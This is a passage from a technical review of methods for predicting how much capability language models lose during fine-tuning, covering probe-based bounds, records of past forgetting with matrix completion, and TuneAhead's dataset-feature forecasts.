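| Simplified bound ($R = 0$) | 81.0% | 14 | 344 of 118,928 |
| Complete bound | 23.8% | 0 | 0 of 34,256 |
| Azuma bound ($R = 0$) | 17.3% | 0 | 0 of 24,688 |
| Any fact with $R < a$ | 31.0% | 0 | 0 of 44,976 |

The simplified bound failed on 34 facts, all with $R \ge a$. The complete bound never certifies such facts, and it held in all 112 conditions. The counts in the last column are stronger evidence than the absence of failures, because the test for a failure is weak. With a bound of 5%, the test registers a failure only if the model forgets a fact in at least 8 of 32 test runs.

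The condition $R < a$ seems to matter more than the probability formula. Models never forgot a fact that met it, whether or not the complete bound certified that fact. But the variance estimate, even when doubled, was too low for 59% of these facts. The bound still held because nearly all the certified facts were far from the boundary.

A large $R$ also appears to indicate that the local model breaks down, not just that leaving $R$ out causes an error. Su and Zhang tried another bound that uses the correct coefficients at each check and so doesn't need $R$. It still failed in five conditions, again only on facts with $R \ge a$. On the facts where the simplified bound failed, the final margins varied between test runs a median of 14.6 times as much as the local model predicted.

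They noticed this pattern after seeing the first results, so they preregistered a test of it on 43 new conditions. The complete bound held in all 43. The simplified bound failed on only three facts, each with $R \ge a$, which is too few to confirm the pattern. An earlier remedy shows why such tests are necessary. It used a summary of each condition to decide whether the simplified bound was safe for all the facts in that condition, and it had no failures in the 41 earlier conditions but failed in 5 of 31 new ones.

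The main weakness of the complete bound is that it certifies few facts. It certified 23.8% of eligible facts, or about 15% of all protected facts. In the new conditions with true facts from CounterFact, which are closer to the knowledge a developer would want to keep, it certified 3% of eligible facts for Qwen3-0.6B and 10% for Llama 3.2 1B.

Most of the uncertified facts also survived. Across all conditions, models forgot eligible facts in only about 3% of cases, so predicting that every fact that survived the reference run would survive again would be right about 97% of the time. The complete bound is therefore a very loose limit on total capability loss, since it cannot rule out the loss of three-quarters of the eligible facts.

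A simpler rule, which needs no probes, certifies every fact whose margin stayed at least 0.66 above the boundary throughout the reference run. In the 71 new conditions, it certified 12% of eligible facts without a failure, compared with 19% for the complete bound.

A developer also cannot reuse the results for another starting model. The number of forgetting events in a condition ranged from 0 to 233 depending on the random seed, even with the same model family, data source and learning rate. When the researchers rebuilt one condition with the same settings, software and type of GPU, they got a different starting state and a different outcome.

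### Cost and scope

The reference run and the probes are themselves training, so this method belongs with trial runs and not with static measures. At each check, the probes repeat the rest of the run 16 times, twice for each direction. For a 40-step run, that takes

$$16 \times (40 + 30 + 20 + 10) = 1{,}600 \text{ steps},$$

as much as 40 ordinary runs. For 80 steps it takes 5,760 steps, or 72 runs. The median costs that Su and Zhang report are slightly lower, at 38 and 68 runs. The number of steps grows roughly with the square of the run's length, so a 480-step run with checks every ten steps would need about 390 runs' worth of probes. Spacing the checks further apart would reduce the cost but might miss changes in the response.

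Repeating the real run is often a better use of the compute. If a model forgets a fact in 5% of runs, the fact has a $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%, chance of surviving 59 runs. So if a fact survives 59 runs, we can say with 95% confidence that the model forgets it in fewer than 5% of runs. For 80-step runs, this takes less compute than the probes. It also works with any training method and doesn't exclude facts with a large $R$. Su and Zhang suggest that such probabilities are useful when developers repeat the same update many times from one starting state, for example to adapt a shared model for many users. A team that plans a single run could do it and test the result.

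Real alignment runs are also much longer. A 40-step run with batches of eight covers 320 examples. In *Beyond Distribution Matching*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base for 478 steps of 128 examples each on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions and responses. With ordinary SFT, the model's MATH-500 score fell from 48.1 to 28.0.

Some forgetting may not appear in a short run. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output but could still interpret those rules in context. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more steps, as random noise in the updates accumulated. At a tenth of the learning rate, the models would take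 about 10 times as many steps to stop using the rules and about 100 times as many to lose the ability to interpret them. Probes that cover 40 steps could easily miss the slower loss.

The choice of optimizer is a more immediate obstacle. Doubling a nudge roughly doubled its effect on the margins throughout the run with plain gradient descent, but only for about the first ten steps with Adam, probably because a nudge also changes how Adam scales later updates. Huang and colleagues used AdamW and updated all the weights when they measured the safety tax. Su and Zhang did not test their bounds with AdamW or with all the weights being updated.

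They didn't test alignment data either. Their models learned new facts, and each protected fact had four possible answers, which made the margin easy to define. A model that solves a mathematics problem through a long chain of thought can go wrong at any of hundreds of tokens, so no single margin determines whether it reaches the right answer. The method would be easiest to extend to multiple-choice tests that a model answers directly.

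## Forecasting from records of earlier fine-tuning runs

The bounds in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* require dozens of extra runs for each new dataset, and those runs give no information about the next dataset. Xisen Jin and Xiang Ren of the University of Southern California instead record what a model forgot in earlier fine-tuning runs and look for patterns that carry over to new ones. Nearly all their evidence comes from ordinary language tasks, and they include only a few safety datasets.

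### Which old answers a single correction will flip

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, studied BART0 and two sizes of FLAN-T5, instruction-tuned models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters. They took a question that a model got wrong, trained the model on that question alone, and checked which of its correct answers on 3,600 old examples had become wrong. Between 1% and 10% of the old examples changed from right to wrong. After repeating this for many questions, they fitted forecasting models to some of the corrections and tested them on the rest.

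The flips can look arbitrary. In one case, correcting FLAN-T5's answer to a question about research methods made it label two questions about losing weight quickly as "not duplicates", although it had previously recognised them as duplicates. On the research question, the correction lowered the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) of "not" by 3.38 and "duplicates" by 3.78, which did no harm because neither word was a likely answer there. About a tenth of the change carried over to the weight-loss pair, lowering "not" by 0.26 and "duplicates" by 0.40. "Duplicates" had led by only 0.07, so "not" overtook it.

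To first order, the change in an old example's logits is

$$\Delta f(x_{\text{old}}) \approx \Theta(x_{\text{old}},x_{\text{new}})\,\Theta(x_{\text{new}},x_{\text{new}})^{-1}\,\Delta f(x_{\text{new}}),$$

where $\Theta$ contains inner products of the logits' gradients. These are too expensive to compute when the whole model trains, so Jin and Ren replaced them with a similarity score that a small network learns from the record. Their logit forecast multiplies the new example's logit change by this score, adds the result to the old logits and checks whether the right answer still leads. Someone has to make the correction first to find out how the new example's logits change.

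Their other forecast needs no training on the new example. A small network turns each example into a vector $h$, and the forecast probability of a flip is

$$\sigma(h_{\text{old}}\cdot h_{\text{new}} + b_{\text{old}}).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and $b_{\text{old}}$ is the log odds that the old example flipped in earlier corrections. The baseline does not use the new example and predicts a flip for every old example that flipped often before.

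The table compares the forecasts by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted flips that occur) with recall (the share of actual flips that the forecast predicted). A perfect forecast scores 100.

| Forecast | BART0, full fine-tuning | FLAN-T5 780M, full fine-tuning | FLAN-T5 780M, LoRA | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequency only | 55.8 | 48.4 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Logits | 57.2 | 40.9 | 36.5 | 31.4 |
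| Learned vectors | 67.2 | 51.5 | 48.7 | 43.0 |

The logit forecast beat the baseline only on BART0. The forecast using learned vectors did best throughout, but led by only 1.6 points on the largest model. Most of what a forecast can learn there seems to be which old examples the model forgets easily, whatever it learns next.

The forecasts were also less accurate when conditions differed from those in the record. When Jin and Ren tested BART0 on kinds of task missing from the record, F1 for the learned vectors fell from 75 to about 50, while forecasts based on past frequency scored 46. In a long series of corrections to the 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5, F1 for the learned vectors fell from 40.0 at the tenth correction to 12.4 at the two-hundredth, by which time the model had changed considerably from the one in the record.

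### A table of tasks and old examples

Jin and Ren's *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2025) extends the idea from single questions to whole datasets. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model with public pretraining data, on each of 85 instruction tasks, starting from the same weights every time. After each run they measured how much log-perplexity (the average loss) had risen on 141,876 chunks of pretraining text. The results form a table of about 12 million entries, with a row for each task and a column for each chunk. They built similar tables for other open models, using between 19 and 142 tasks.

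Such a table is useful for forecasting if it has low rank. In a table of rank one, each entry is the product of two numbers, $z_{ij} = \alpha_i\beta_j$, where $\alpha_i$ is how damaging task $i$ is and $\beta_j$ is how fragile old example $j$ is. A table of rank three is the sum of three such patterns. This is a table of rank one with a missing entry:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
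| Task A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Task B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Task C | 0.06 | 0.03 | ? |

For tasks A and B, the rise on example 3 is 2.5 times the rise on example 1, so the missing entry is 2.5 × 0.06 = 0.15. The entry for example 1 would have been enough to fill in the rest of task C's row.

A few patterns describe real tables only approximately, so more measurements are needed. Jin and Ren trained a model on a new task, measured the effect on 30 randomly chosen old examples, and estimated the rest of the new task's row by matrix completion, a technique from recommender systems. One version fits a small number of patterns to the whole table. Another finds earlier tasks that had similar effects on the 30 examples and averages their rows.

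For the OLMo models, one pattern explains more than half of the variation and three explain at least 69%. In an 85-row table of random numbers, three patterns would explain only about 4%. When Jin and Ren compared models on the same 19 tasks, three patterns explained over 88% of the variation for the older Pythia and MPT models, about 75% for OLMo-7B and about 65% for OLMo2. Little of the remaining variation is probably noise, since OLMo-7B runs that differed only in their random seed had results with a correlation of 0.94.

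More capable models thus seem to forget in more complicated ways. An experiment with rotated images of digits suggests a reason. One pattern explained over 80% of the variation when the new rotations were outside the range the network already knew, but only about 50% when they were inside it. A broadly knowledgeable model's knowledge overlaps with most new tasks, which may make forgetting harder to forecast in current models than in OLMo2.

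### How accurate the completed rows are

Jin and Ren compared matrix completion with a model that forecasts forgetting from sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. They fitted both to the same record. In the table, "familiar" tasks come from the same collections as the tasks in the record, and "unfamiliar" tasks come from other collections. The figures are root mean square errors, so lower is better.

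| Model | New tasks | Matrix completion | Embeddings | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Familiar | 2.79 | 2.81 | 2.76 |
| OLMo-1B | Unfamiliar | 2.82 | 3.53 | 2.76 |
| OLMo-7B | Familiar | 7.14 | 7.44 | 7.09 |
| OLMo-7B | Unfamiliar | 5.76 | 6.16 | 5.75 |
| MPT-7B | Familiar | 10.41 | 13.86 | 10.20 |
| MPT-7B | Unfamiliar | 7.03 | 10.59 | 7.00 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | Familiar | 13.74 | 13.94 | 13.25 |
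| OLMo-7B-Instruct | Unfamiliar | 38.90 | 41.22 | 40.36 |

The errors are evidently in rescaled units, because OLMo-7B's log-perplexity is only about 2.3. They can therefore be compared only within a row. Matrix completion beat embeddings in every row, but on familiar tasks its advantage was under 5% for three of the four models. That is a small gain, given that the 30 measurements the method uses require training on the new task first. The embedding forecast needs only the text of the new task and the existing record, so a developer could compute it before training.

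A very simple model also achieves much of this accuracy. It adds one number for the task to one number for the old example, so it ranks the old examples in the same order for every task. Its error on OLMo-7B's familiar tasks was 7.40, compared with 7.14 for the best matrix completion.

Jin and Ren also forecast which old questions with a definite answer OLMo-7B-Instruct would get wrong after training. On familiar tasks, matrix completion reached an F1 of 58.2, compared with 55.5 for embeddings and 6.4 for random guessing. On unfamiliar tasks, matrix completion scored 43.6 and embeddings scored 43.0.

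A team choosing between two datasets mainly needs to know which one will do more damage overall, and matrix completion can't predict this before training. In a rank-one table, the earlier rows determine how fragile each old example is, but the new task's $\alpha$ comes entirely from the entries measured after training on it. The average of those 30 entries would already give a rough estimate of the total damage. The record of earlier runs adds information about which old examples are damaged.

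### Why similarity of meaning predicts so little

One might expect new data to damage the old examples that resemble it most, or perhaps those that resemble it least. Jin and Ren found almost no relation in either direction. These are the correlations between forgetting in OLMo-1B and several measures that compare a new task with an old example:

| Measure | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
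| Shared words, weighted by rarity | −0.049 |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.021 |
| Opposition between the new and old gradients | 0.061 |
| Old gradient times the actual change in weights | −0.003 |

The last result is the most surprising, because that measure uses the finished run and should approximate the rise in loss directly. One possible reason is that Jin and Ren compressed the gradients by random projection, which adds noise that can be larger than a small inner product. Another is that the higher-order terms dominate, which would happen if the old gradients were small. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, by contrast, dot products ranked forgotten questions well, though that experiment used questions with definite answers instead of pretraining text.

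The embedding forecast can still do well because it can learn from earlier runs which kinds of old text are easily forgotten, without having to assume that similar texts interfere with each other. The base model's loss predicted forgetting in work by Feng and colleagues, so even without earlier runs, it might give a rough estimate of how easily a text is forgotten.

Similarity between two new tasks may be more informative than similarity between new and old data. One pattern in OLMo-1B's table distinguished three tasks that all involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, and these tasks made the model forget similar sets of old examples. Other patterns have no obvious explanation. For instance, OLMo-7B forgot pages from the programming site Stack Overflow less when it learned summarisation and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks.

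### Replaying the examples most at risk

Forecasts for individual examples can guide replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Jin and Ren first tested this on models that corrected errors one after another. The table gives the percentage drop in correct old answers when they replayed the same number of examples each time.

| Model | No replay | Random examples | Forecast to flip | Actually flipped |
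|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, full fine-tuning | 9.3 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| FLAN-T5 780M, LoRA | 5.5 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

These scores cover old examples that the model could have seen again during replay. On other questions from the same old tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.6 without replay, 47.5 with random replay and 49.3 with replay guided by the forecast, a smaller benefit. Replaying more random examples is an easy alternative. For the 780-million-parameter model with full fine-tuning, replay guided by the forecast is equivalent to two to five times as much random replay according to the paper's text, but the figures in its table imply less than twice as much.

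The benefit of using forecasts to choose replay examples nearly disappears when the model trains on whole datasets. *Predicting Example Forgetting in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, a University of Southern California project page, reports that OLMo-7B's log-perplexity on old text was 2.3092 without replay, 2.2747 with random replay and 2.2730 with forecast-based replay. Choosing examples by their actual forgetting lowered it only to 2.2711, so even a perfect forecast would have added little to random replay.

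Replay did not protect benchmark scores much either. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of general instructions, OLMo-7B-Instruct's score on IFEval fell from 39.9 to 17.7. Replaying random examples raised the final score to 18.2, and replaying examples chosen using the forecast raised it to 18.3. Jin and Ren found no statistically significant improvement on any benchmark.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a stronger untargeted method, which combines replay of data that approximates the old training data with a small KL penalty. The method reduced forgetting more than sevenfold, and the models learned the new tasks as well as with ordinary LoRA. A forecast would have to improve on it to justify the effort of compiling a record.

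### What the method requires

Building the record takes dozens of fine-tuning runs from one starting model, plus a test of every old example after each run. Jin and Ren built a separate table for each model, so a team that releases a new starting model would probably have to build a new table.

The method also requires old data. Some was available in the case described in *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), because the starting model, Nemotron 3 Super, has public post-training data. Jupiter-N's developers replayed some of that data together with text that the model had generated. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that language models can generate samples that approximate their pretraining data. A team without the original data could try using such samples as the columns of its table. It could also use benchmark questions, which would bring the forecast closer to capability loss.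 Predicting a benchmark score from features of the dataset, however, would avoid the table altogether.

Finally, measuring the 30 entries for a new task requires some training on that task. Jin and Ren's offline version completes a full run, measures the entries and then trains again with replay. Their online version measures them after the first 10% of the steps. Matrix completion should therefore be grouped with methods that use trial runs. It saves computation when the old data are vast. For example, testing OLMo-7B on all 141,876 chunks takes several times as much computation as fine-tuning it on 8,000 examples. For a benchmark of a few hundred questions, a team that has finished the run can test the model directly.

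### Whether alignment data fit the pattern

Three of the 142 tasks in OLMo-7B-Instruct's table are safety datasets: CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. Jin and Ren tested the forecasts on CoCoNot and WildJailbreak but did not report separate forecast errors for them. They reported average benchmark scores after training on four datasets, these two and two on mathematics. IFEval fell from 39.9 to 21.0, two other benchmarks fell by about a point, and the remaining two rose by almost 2 points. It is unclear from these averages how much of the drop in IFEval is due to the safety datasets.

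If a model tends to forget some old examples whatever it learns, records of fine-tuning on ordinary tasks should also help forecast the damage from safety training. Heavy forgetting might even be easier to forecast. When Jin and Ren raised OLMo-7B's learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, the model forgot much more, and three patterns explained 96% of the variation in forgetting instead of 75%. Huang's team used ten times the higher of these rates in their safety training.

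But matrix completion can only recombine patterns already in the record. Suppose task C in the small table is DirectRefusal, examples 1 and 2 are encyclopedia articles, and example 3 is a mathematics problem with a long chain of thought. DirectRefusal trains the model to skip its reasoning, which might raise the loss on example 3 by 0.60. The forecast would still be 0.15, because the entries for the two articles don't reflect this effect and no earlier task taught the model to skip its reasoning. The version that averages earlier rows can't forecast a rise larger than the largest on record. The drop in F1 from 58 to 44 on unfamiliar tasks suggests that even ordinary differences between collections make the forecasts less accurate.

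For a direct test, researchers could add DirectRefusal, SafeChain, STAR-1 and other safety datasets to the table as new rows, with worked mathematics solutions among the columns. They could then fit the patterns using only ordinary tasks and compare the errors on the safety rows with the errors on held-out ordinary tasks. If the errors on the safety rows were much larger, they could refit the patterns with a few of those rows included to see whether safety datasets share a pattern of their own.

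## Dataset statistics compared with a short trial run

A forecaster can summarise each dataset in a few numbers, rather than track every old example, and learn from earlier runs how those numbers relate to the final benchmark score. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long et al., 2026) tested this on more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs and is the most direct comparison so far of these static measures with a trial run. Its datasets contain general instructions but no refusal or preference data.

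### The 24 features

All runs in the main experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used LoRA. Luo's team made many versions of public instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. They took samples of 500 to 25,000 examples, selected subject areas, added examples written by language models and corrupted up to 20% of the labels. The score to predict was accuracy on MMLU, averaged over three random seeds.

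Fourteen features are static:

- **Size and form:** the number of examples, their length, the ratio of response length to prompt length, and the share of code and special characters.
- **Wording:** the variety of the vocabulary, the share of repeated phrases, and the grammatical complexity of the prompts.
- **Meaning:** near-duplicates, outliers among the sentence embeddings, the similarity of responses to their prompts, the variety of the responses, and how much of each response repeats its prompt.
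- **Fit to the model:** perplexity under the starting model, and the KL divergence between the dataset's word frequencies and those of a pretraining corpus.

The other ten features come from a trial run of 100 steps. Three measure the initial training loss, how fast the loss falls and how much it fluctuates. Three measure the size, consistency and sparsity of the gradients. The rest are the distance the weights move, the share of inactive units, the flatness of the loss (how little it rises under small random changes to the weights) and the drop in score on an unrelated task, which is an early measurement of forgetting. The initial loss can be measured before any training, so it is also a static measure.

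LightGBM, a standard method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, predicts a score from the features. It has to be trained on completed runs, so even the purely static forecast depends on a record of earlier fine-tuning, as Jin and Ren's method does.

### How large the errors were

The table gives the root-mean-square error in points of MMLU accuracy and the percentage of held-out runs for which the forecast came within 1 or 3 points.

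| Forecast based on | Error | Within 1 point | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss after 100 steps, extrapolated | 7.43 | 11.2 | 32.8 |
| Perplexity alone | 6.58 | 8.6 | 32.8 |
| 14 static features | 3.50 | 14.9 | 49.3 |
| 10 trial-run features | 3.38 | 19.8 | 55.6 |
| Slope of the loss in the trial run | 3.33 | 29.9 | 67.5 |
| Small proxy models | 2.11 | 40.7 | 85.8 |
| All 24 features | 1.47 | 50.0 | 95.1 |

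(The paper puts the number of held-out runs at 370, but its percentages fit 268.)

The static dataset features predicted capability loss about as well as the trial run did, and combining the two more than halved the error. The slope of the trial run's loss alone did at least as well as all ten trial-run features together. The trial run takes about 4% of the compute of a full run. Doubling its length to 200 steps raised the share of forecasts within 2 points of the actual result only from 82.5% to 82.8%.

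The proxy models are the strongest competing baseline. *ProxyLM* (Anugraha, Winata and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for translation and other multilingual tasks. A forecaster fine-tunes much smaller models on the same data, or uses existing models without further tuning, and predicts the large model's score from theirs. Luo's team used proxies of 135 to 560 million parameters. Models that small usually score little better than guessing on MMLU, so much of this baseline's accuracy may have come from dataset features, if the team included them as the method allows.

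Luo and colleagues omit an obvious baseline: a forecaster who has already trained for 100 steps could test the model on MMLU at that point. The feature that measures early forgetting comes close to this, but they do not report how well it predicts the final score by itself. They also do not report a forecast based only on the number of examples.

### What an R² of 0.96 means here

The static forecast has an R² of 0.96, which sounds almost perfect. R² compares the error with the spread of the outcomes:

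$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{error}^2}{\text{spread}^2}, \qquad \text{so}\qquad \text{spread} = \frac{3.5}{\sqrt{1-0.96}} = \frac{3.5}{0.2} = 17.5.$$

The other rows also imply a standard deviation of about 17 points. Always predicting the average score would therefore miss by about 17 points, so an error of 3.5 is a large improvement. But if a developer's candidate runs differed by only 2 points, the same error would be worse than predicting the average. A predictor fitted only to such runs might be more accurate on them, though Luo's team did not try this.

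Suppose fine-tuning on one dataset would lower a model's capability score by one point and on another by three. If the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, forecasts from perplexity would rank the two datasets correctly 59% of the time, compared with 66% for the static features, 83% for all 24 features and 50% for random guessing.

The static features may rank datasets somewhat better than their R² of 0.96 suggests. Their forecasts have a correlation of 0.99 with the actual scores, which would give a higher R² if the forecasts weren't systematically off. Rescaling the forecasts could cut the error to between 1.7 and 2.9 points, depending on the unrounded correlation. Some of the trial run's apparent benefit may therefore come from better calibration.

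### Nearly every run lost ability

Luo and colleagues do not report the starting model's MMLU score, but other sources do. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 74.2 for the base model, and *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) gives the same score for the instruction-tuned version. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) measured 76.6 when the model reasoned before answering.

Only 2.9% of the held-out runs ended above 70, so about 97% lost more than 4 points. More than half ended below 50, a loss of at least 24 points. The average forecast was 45.

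Ordinary instruction tuning does not lower MMLU scores nearly this much. In *Rethinking Local Learning*, the same model scored 73.1 and 73.6 after full fine-tuning on two public instruction datasets. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), a Qwen model trained with LoRA scored about 74 whether the instructions were clean or deliberately garbled. That experiment did not change the responses, whereas Luo's team also corrupted labels. Still, corruption of at most 20% seems a weak explanation for an average loss of almost 30 points.

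High learning rates may be part of the reason. The paper lists rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ when describing the experiments, but breaks down the results for 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. Some of the loss probably also comes from the format of the responses. One failed run scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its responses presumably contained no usable answer, as in Xie's MMLU-Pro results.

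Luo and colleagues propose using the forecasts to decide which runs to carry out in full. The table shows the results at different minimum scores. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Minimum score | Runs that reached it | Runs forecast to reach it | Successful runs kept | Forecast successes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.0% | 43.4% | 96.0% | 97% |
| 55 | 38.2% | 36.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
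| 60 | 30.3% | 27.6% | 91.3% | 100% |
| 65 | 19.1% | 17.7% | 88.0% | 95% |
| 70 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 84.0% | 28% |

Screening works extremely well with a minimum score of 55, saving 58% of the compute, but with a minimum of 70, only 28% of the approved runs were good enough. Many runs scored between 65 and 70, so a prediction error of a point or two could be enough to approve a run wrongly. The 28% is imprecise because only about ten runs passed 70. However, this range matters most for the alignment tax, because a developer who wants to know whether a run will lose one point or three is working above 70, where the experiment has almost no data.

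The severe losses also help explain why perplexity predicted so well. It accounts for 85% of the variation, much more than its weaker and less consistent relation to benchmark gains in Harada's experiments would suggest. Corrupted responses don't fit their prompts, so the starting model assigns them low probability. Perplexity may have mostly identified the corrupted datasets here, and it would have less to detect in a set of carefully written refusals.

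Losses on other benchmarks may also not show up in MMLU scores. In *BQ-LoRA* (2026), fine-tuning on Alpaca with a compressed form of LoRA lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score by 11 points. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the MBE question set lowered its scores by about 19 points on MATH and 23 on IFEval. At high learning rates, scores fell most on tests where the model writes out its response.

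### Which features mattered

Luo's team used SHAP, which divides each forecast into contributions from individual features. The two most important features were the stability and flatness of the loss, both taken from the trial run. Two static features, outliers and near-duplicates, came next.

Loss stability depends on the training settings as well as the data. The training loss fluctuates more with small batches and can jump when the learning rate is too high. Both settings varied between runs, but neither is among the 24 features, so they can affect the forecast only through the trial run. In this experiment, the static forecast explained 96% of the variation without using either setting, so the settings account for at most 4%, unless the learning rate happened to correlate with the type of dataset. The range of settings was narrow, and a wider one could leave much more for the trial run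 to explain.

SHAP also describes how the predictor arrives at its forecast, not what causes a bad run. For the run that scored 20.2%, Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, changed the optimizer's momentum, and removed near-duplicates and outliers. The score rose to 48.7%, still about 25 points below the model's score before fine-tuning. They made all the changes at once, so it is unclear which helped.

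Developers can't copy the warning levels directly from this example. The failed run has a loss stability of 0.20, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for successful ones, but the paper defines this feature as a variance, so lower should be better. The failed run's outlier share is 0.809, but one of the paper's two definitions allows at most one example in nine to be an outlier. The published values were presumably rescaled.

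### New models and new kinds of data

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models. They had to fit a new predictor for each, using records of 400 and 450 runs. The models' starting scores come from the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. The last four columns show errors in points.

| Starting model | Starting MMLU | Perplexity | Loss slope | Proxy models | All 24 features |
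|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.2 | 6.58 | 3.33 | 2.11 | 1.47 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.4 | 10.01 | 7.33 | 6.76 | 5.02 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 44.3 | 9.37 | 7.47 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

The four forecasts rank in the same order for all three models. With all 24 features, however, the error is 3.4 times as large for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 2.6 times as large for Qwen2-0.5B. For Qwen2-0.5B, the error from perplexity is half the difference between the model's starting score and the score expected from random guessing. Luo's team attribute the larger errors to the smaller records. They give no results for the static features alone on Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen2-0.5B, so the close match between static features and trial run has been shown only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

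The main set of fine-tuned models was also tested on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The prediction error was 3.90 points with static features and 2.17 with all 24 features. On a set of 450 runs that trained models to summarise conversations, the full set of features did only slightly better than the proxy models, but the score there measured performance on the trained task rather than forgetting.

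The more serious limitation is the random split between training and test runs. Hundreds of datasets came from the same few sources, so most held-out runs closely resembled training runs, perhaps using the same instructions with a little more noise. In one translation experiment by Anugraha and colleagues, forecasts from dataset and language features had an error of 1.11 points on randomly held-out runs and 8.28 when whole languages were held out. With four proxies added, the error rose only from 1.56 to 3.79. Signals from an actual model seem to carry over to unfamiliar data better than dataset statistics do.

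Safety data would be unfamiliar in this sense. DirectRefusal's responses vary very little, so a predictor might associate it with the repetitive datasets in the record that had poor results. However, Zhang's team found that training on stock refusals did not lower the score of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model but lowered Qwen3-14B's by 13 points. Of the 14 static features, only perplexity and the divergence from the pretraining text could differ between the two models.

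Building the record also takes a lot of compute. In an example by Luo and colleagues, a full run takes about three GPU-hours. A record of 1,300 runs with three seeds each would therefore take about 11,700 GPU-hours. Screening with a minimum score of 55 saves about 1.75 GPU-hours per candidate, so a team would have to screen nearly 6,700 candidates to save as much compute as it used to build the record.

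### How much a trial run can reveal

In a companion paper, Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, ask how accurate any such forecast could be. Let $R$ be the final score and $I_c$ everything the forecaster knows after a trial run of $c$ steps, including the dataset statistics. The best forecast is the average of all outcomes consistent with $I_c$. Its expected squared error, or risk, is the variance that remains:

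$$\text{risk}(c) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid I_\infty)\right]}_{\text{floor}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid I_c)-\mathrm{Var}(R\mid I_\infty)\right]}_{\text{reducible part}}$$

Here $I_\infty$ is a complete record of training. The floor is the uncertainty that would remain even with that record, and the reducible part shrinks as the trial run gets longer. The formula always holds because it only adds and subtracts the same quantity.

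TuneAhead's results give a rough estimate of how much a trial run helps. Adding one to the static features cut the squared error from 12.3 to 2.2, or by about 82%. The remaining 2.2 includes the error floor, any error a longer trial run could remove, and error from the predictor's own imperfections.

Luo, Wang and Tang attribute the floor to causes such as noisy labels and a poor match between data and model. This doesn't quite fit their definition, because a complete record of training includes the final weights, which already reflect any damage from noisy labels. The only remaining uncertainty is the randomness of the test itself, which is close to zero for a multiple-choice test with fixed questions.

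They also argue that the reducible part cannot shrink faster than a power law $Kc^{-\alpha}$, for some positive constants $K$ and $\alpha$. The derivation has three steps.

1. Near a stable solution, the choice of batch at each later step $k$ moves the weights randomly, with a variance proportional to the squared learning rate $\eta_k^2$.
2. If the learning rate falls as $k^{-\rho}$, with $\rho$ above ½ and at most 1, the variance still to come after step $c$ adds up to roughly $c^{-(2\rho-1)}$.
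3. Small changes in the weights change the score roughly in proportion, so the uncertainty about the score shrinks at the same rate, with $\alpha = 2\rho-1$.

If $\alpha$ is 1, doubling the length of the trial run at best halves the remaining variance. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving the variance takes four times as many steps.

The forecaster can then weigh accuracy against compute. If each step costs as much as $\kappa$ units of squared error, the best length for the trial run is

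$$c^\star = \left(\frac{\alpha K}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $K = 400$ and $\kappa = 0.04$, the trial run should last 100 steps. If the floor is zero, the remaining variance is 4, which corresponds to a typical error of 2 points.

The derivation assumes that training never ends, but in a real run the learning rate often falls linearly to zero. For that schedule, step 1 gives $(1-s)^3$ as the share of the random variance still to come after a fraction $s$ of the run, which is 88% after 4% of the run. A trial run that short can hardly predict the effect of later batches, so it must have helped TuneAhead by showing how the model reacts to a particular dataset and learning rate. TuneAhead also predicts averages over three seeds, and averaging removes much of the random variation that this theory describes.

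### Three regimes

Luo, Wang and Tang use the floor and the exponent $\alpha$ to sort fine-tuning tasks into three regimes.

- **Static-sufficient:** uncertainty disappears almost immediately, so dataset statistics are nearly as good as a trial run. Their example is SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative.
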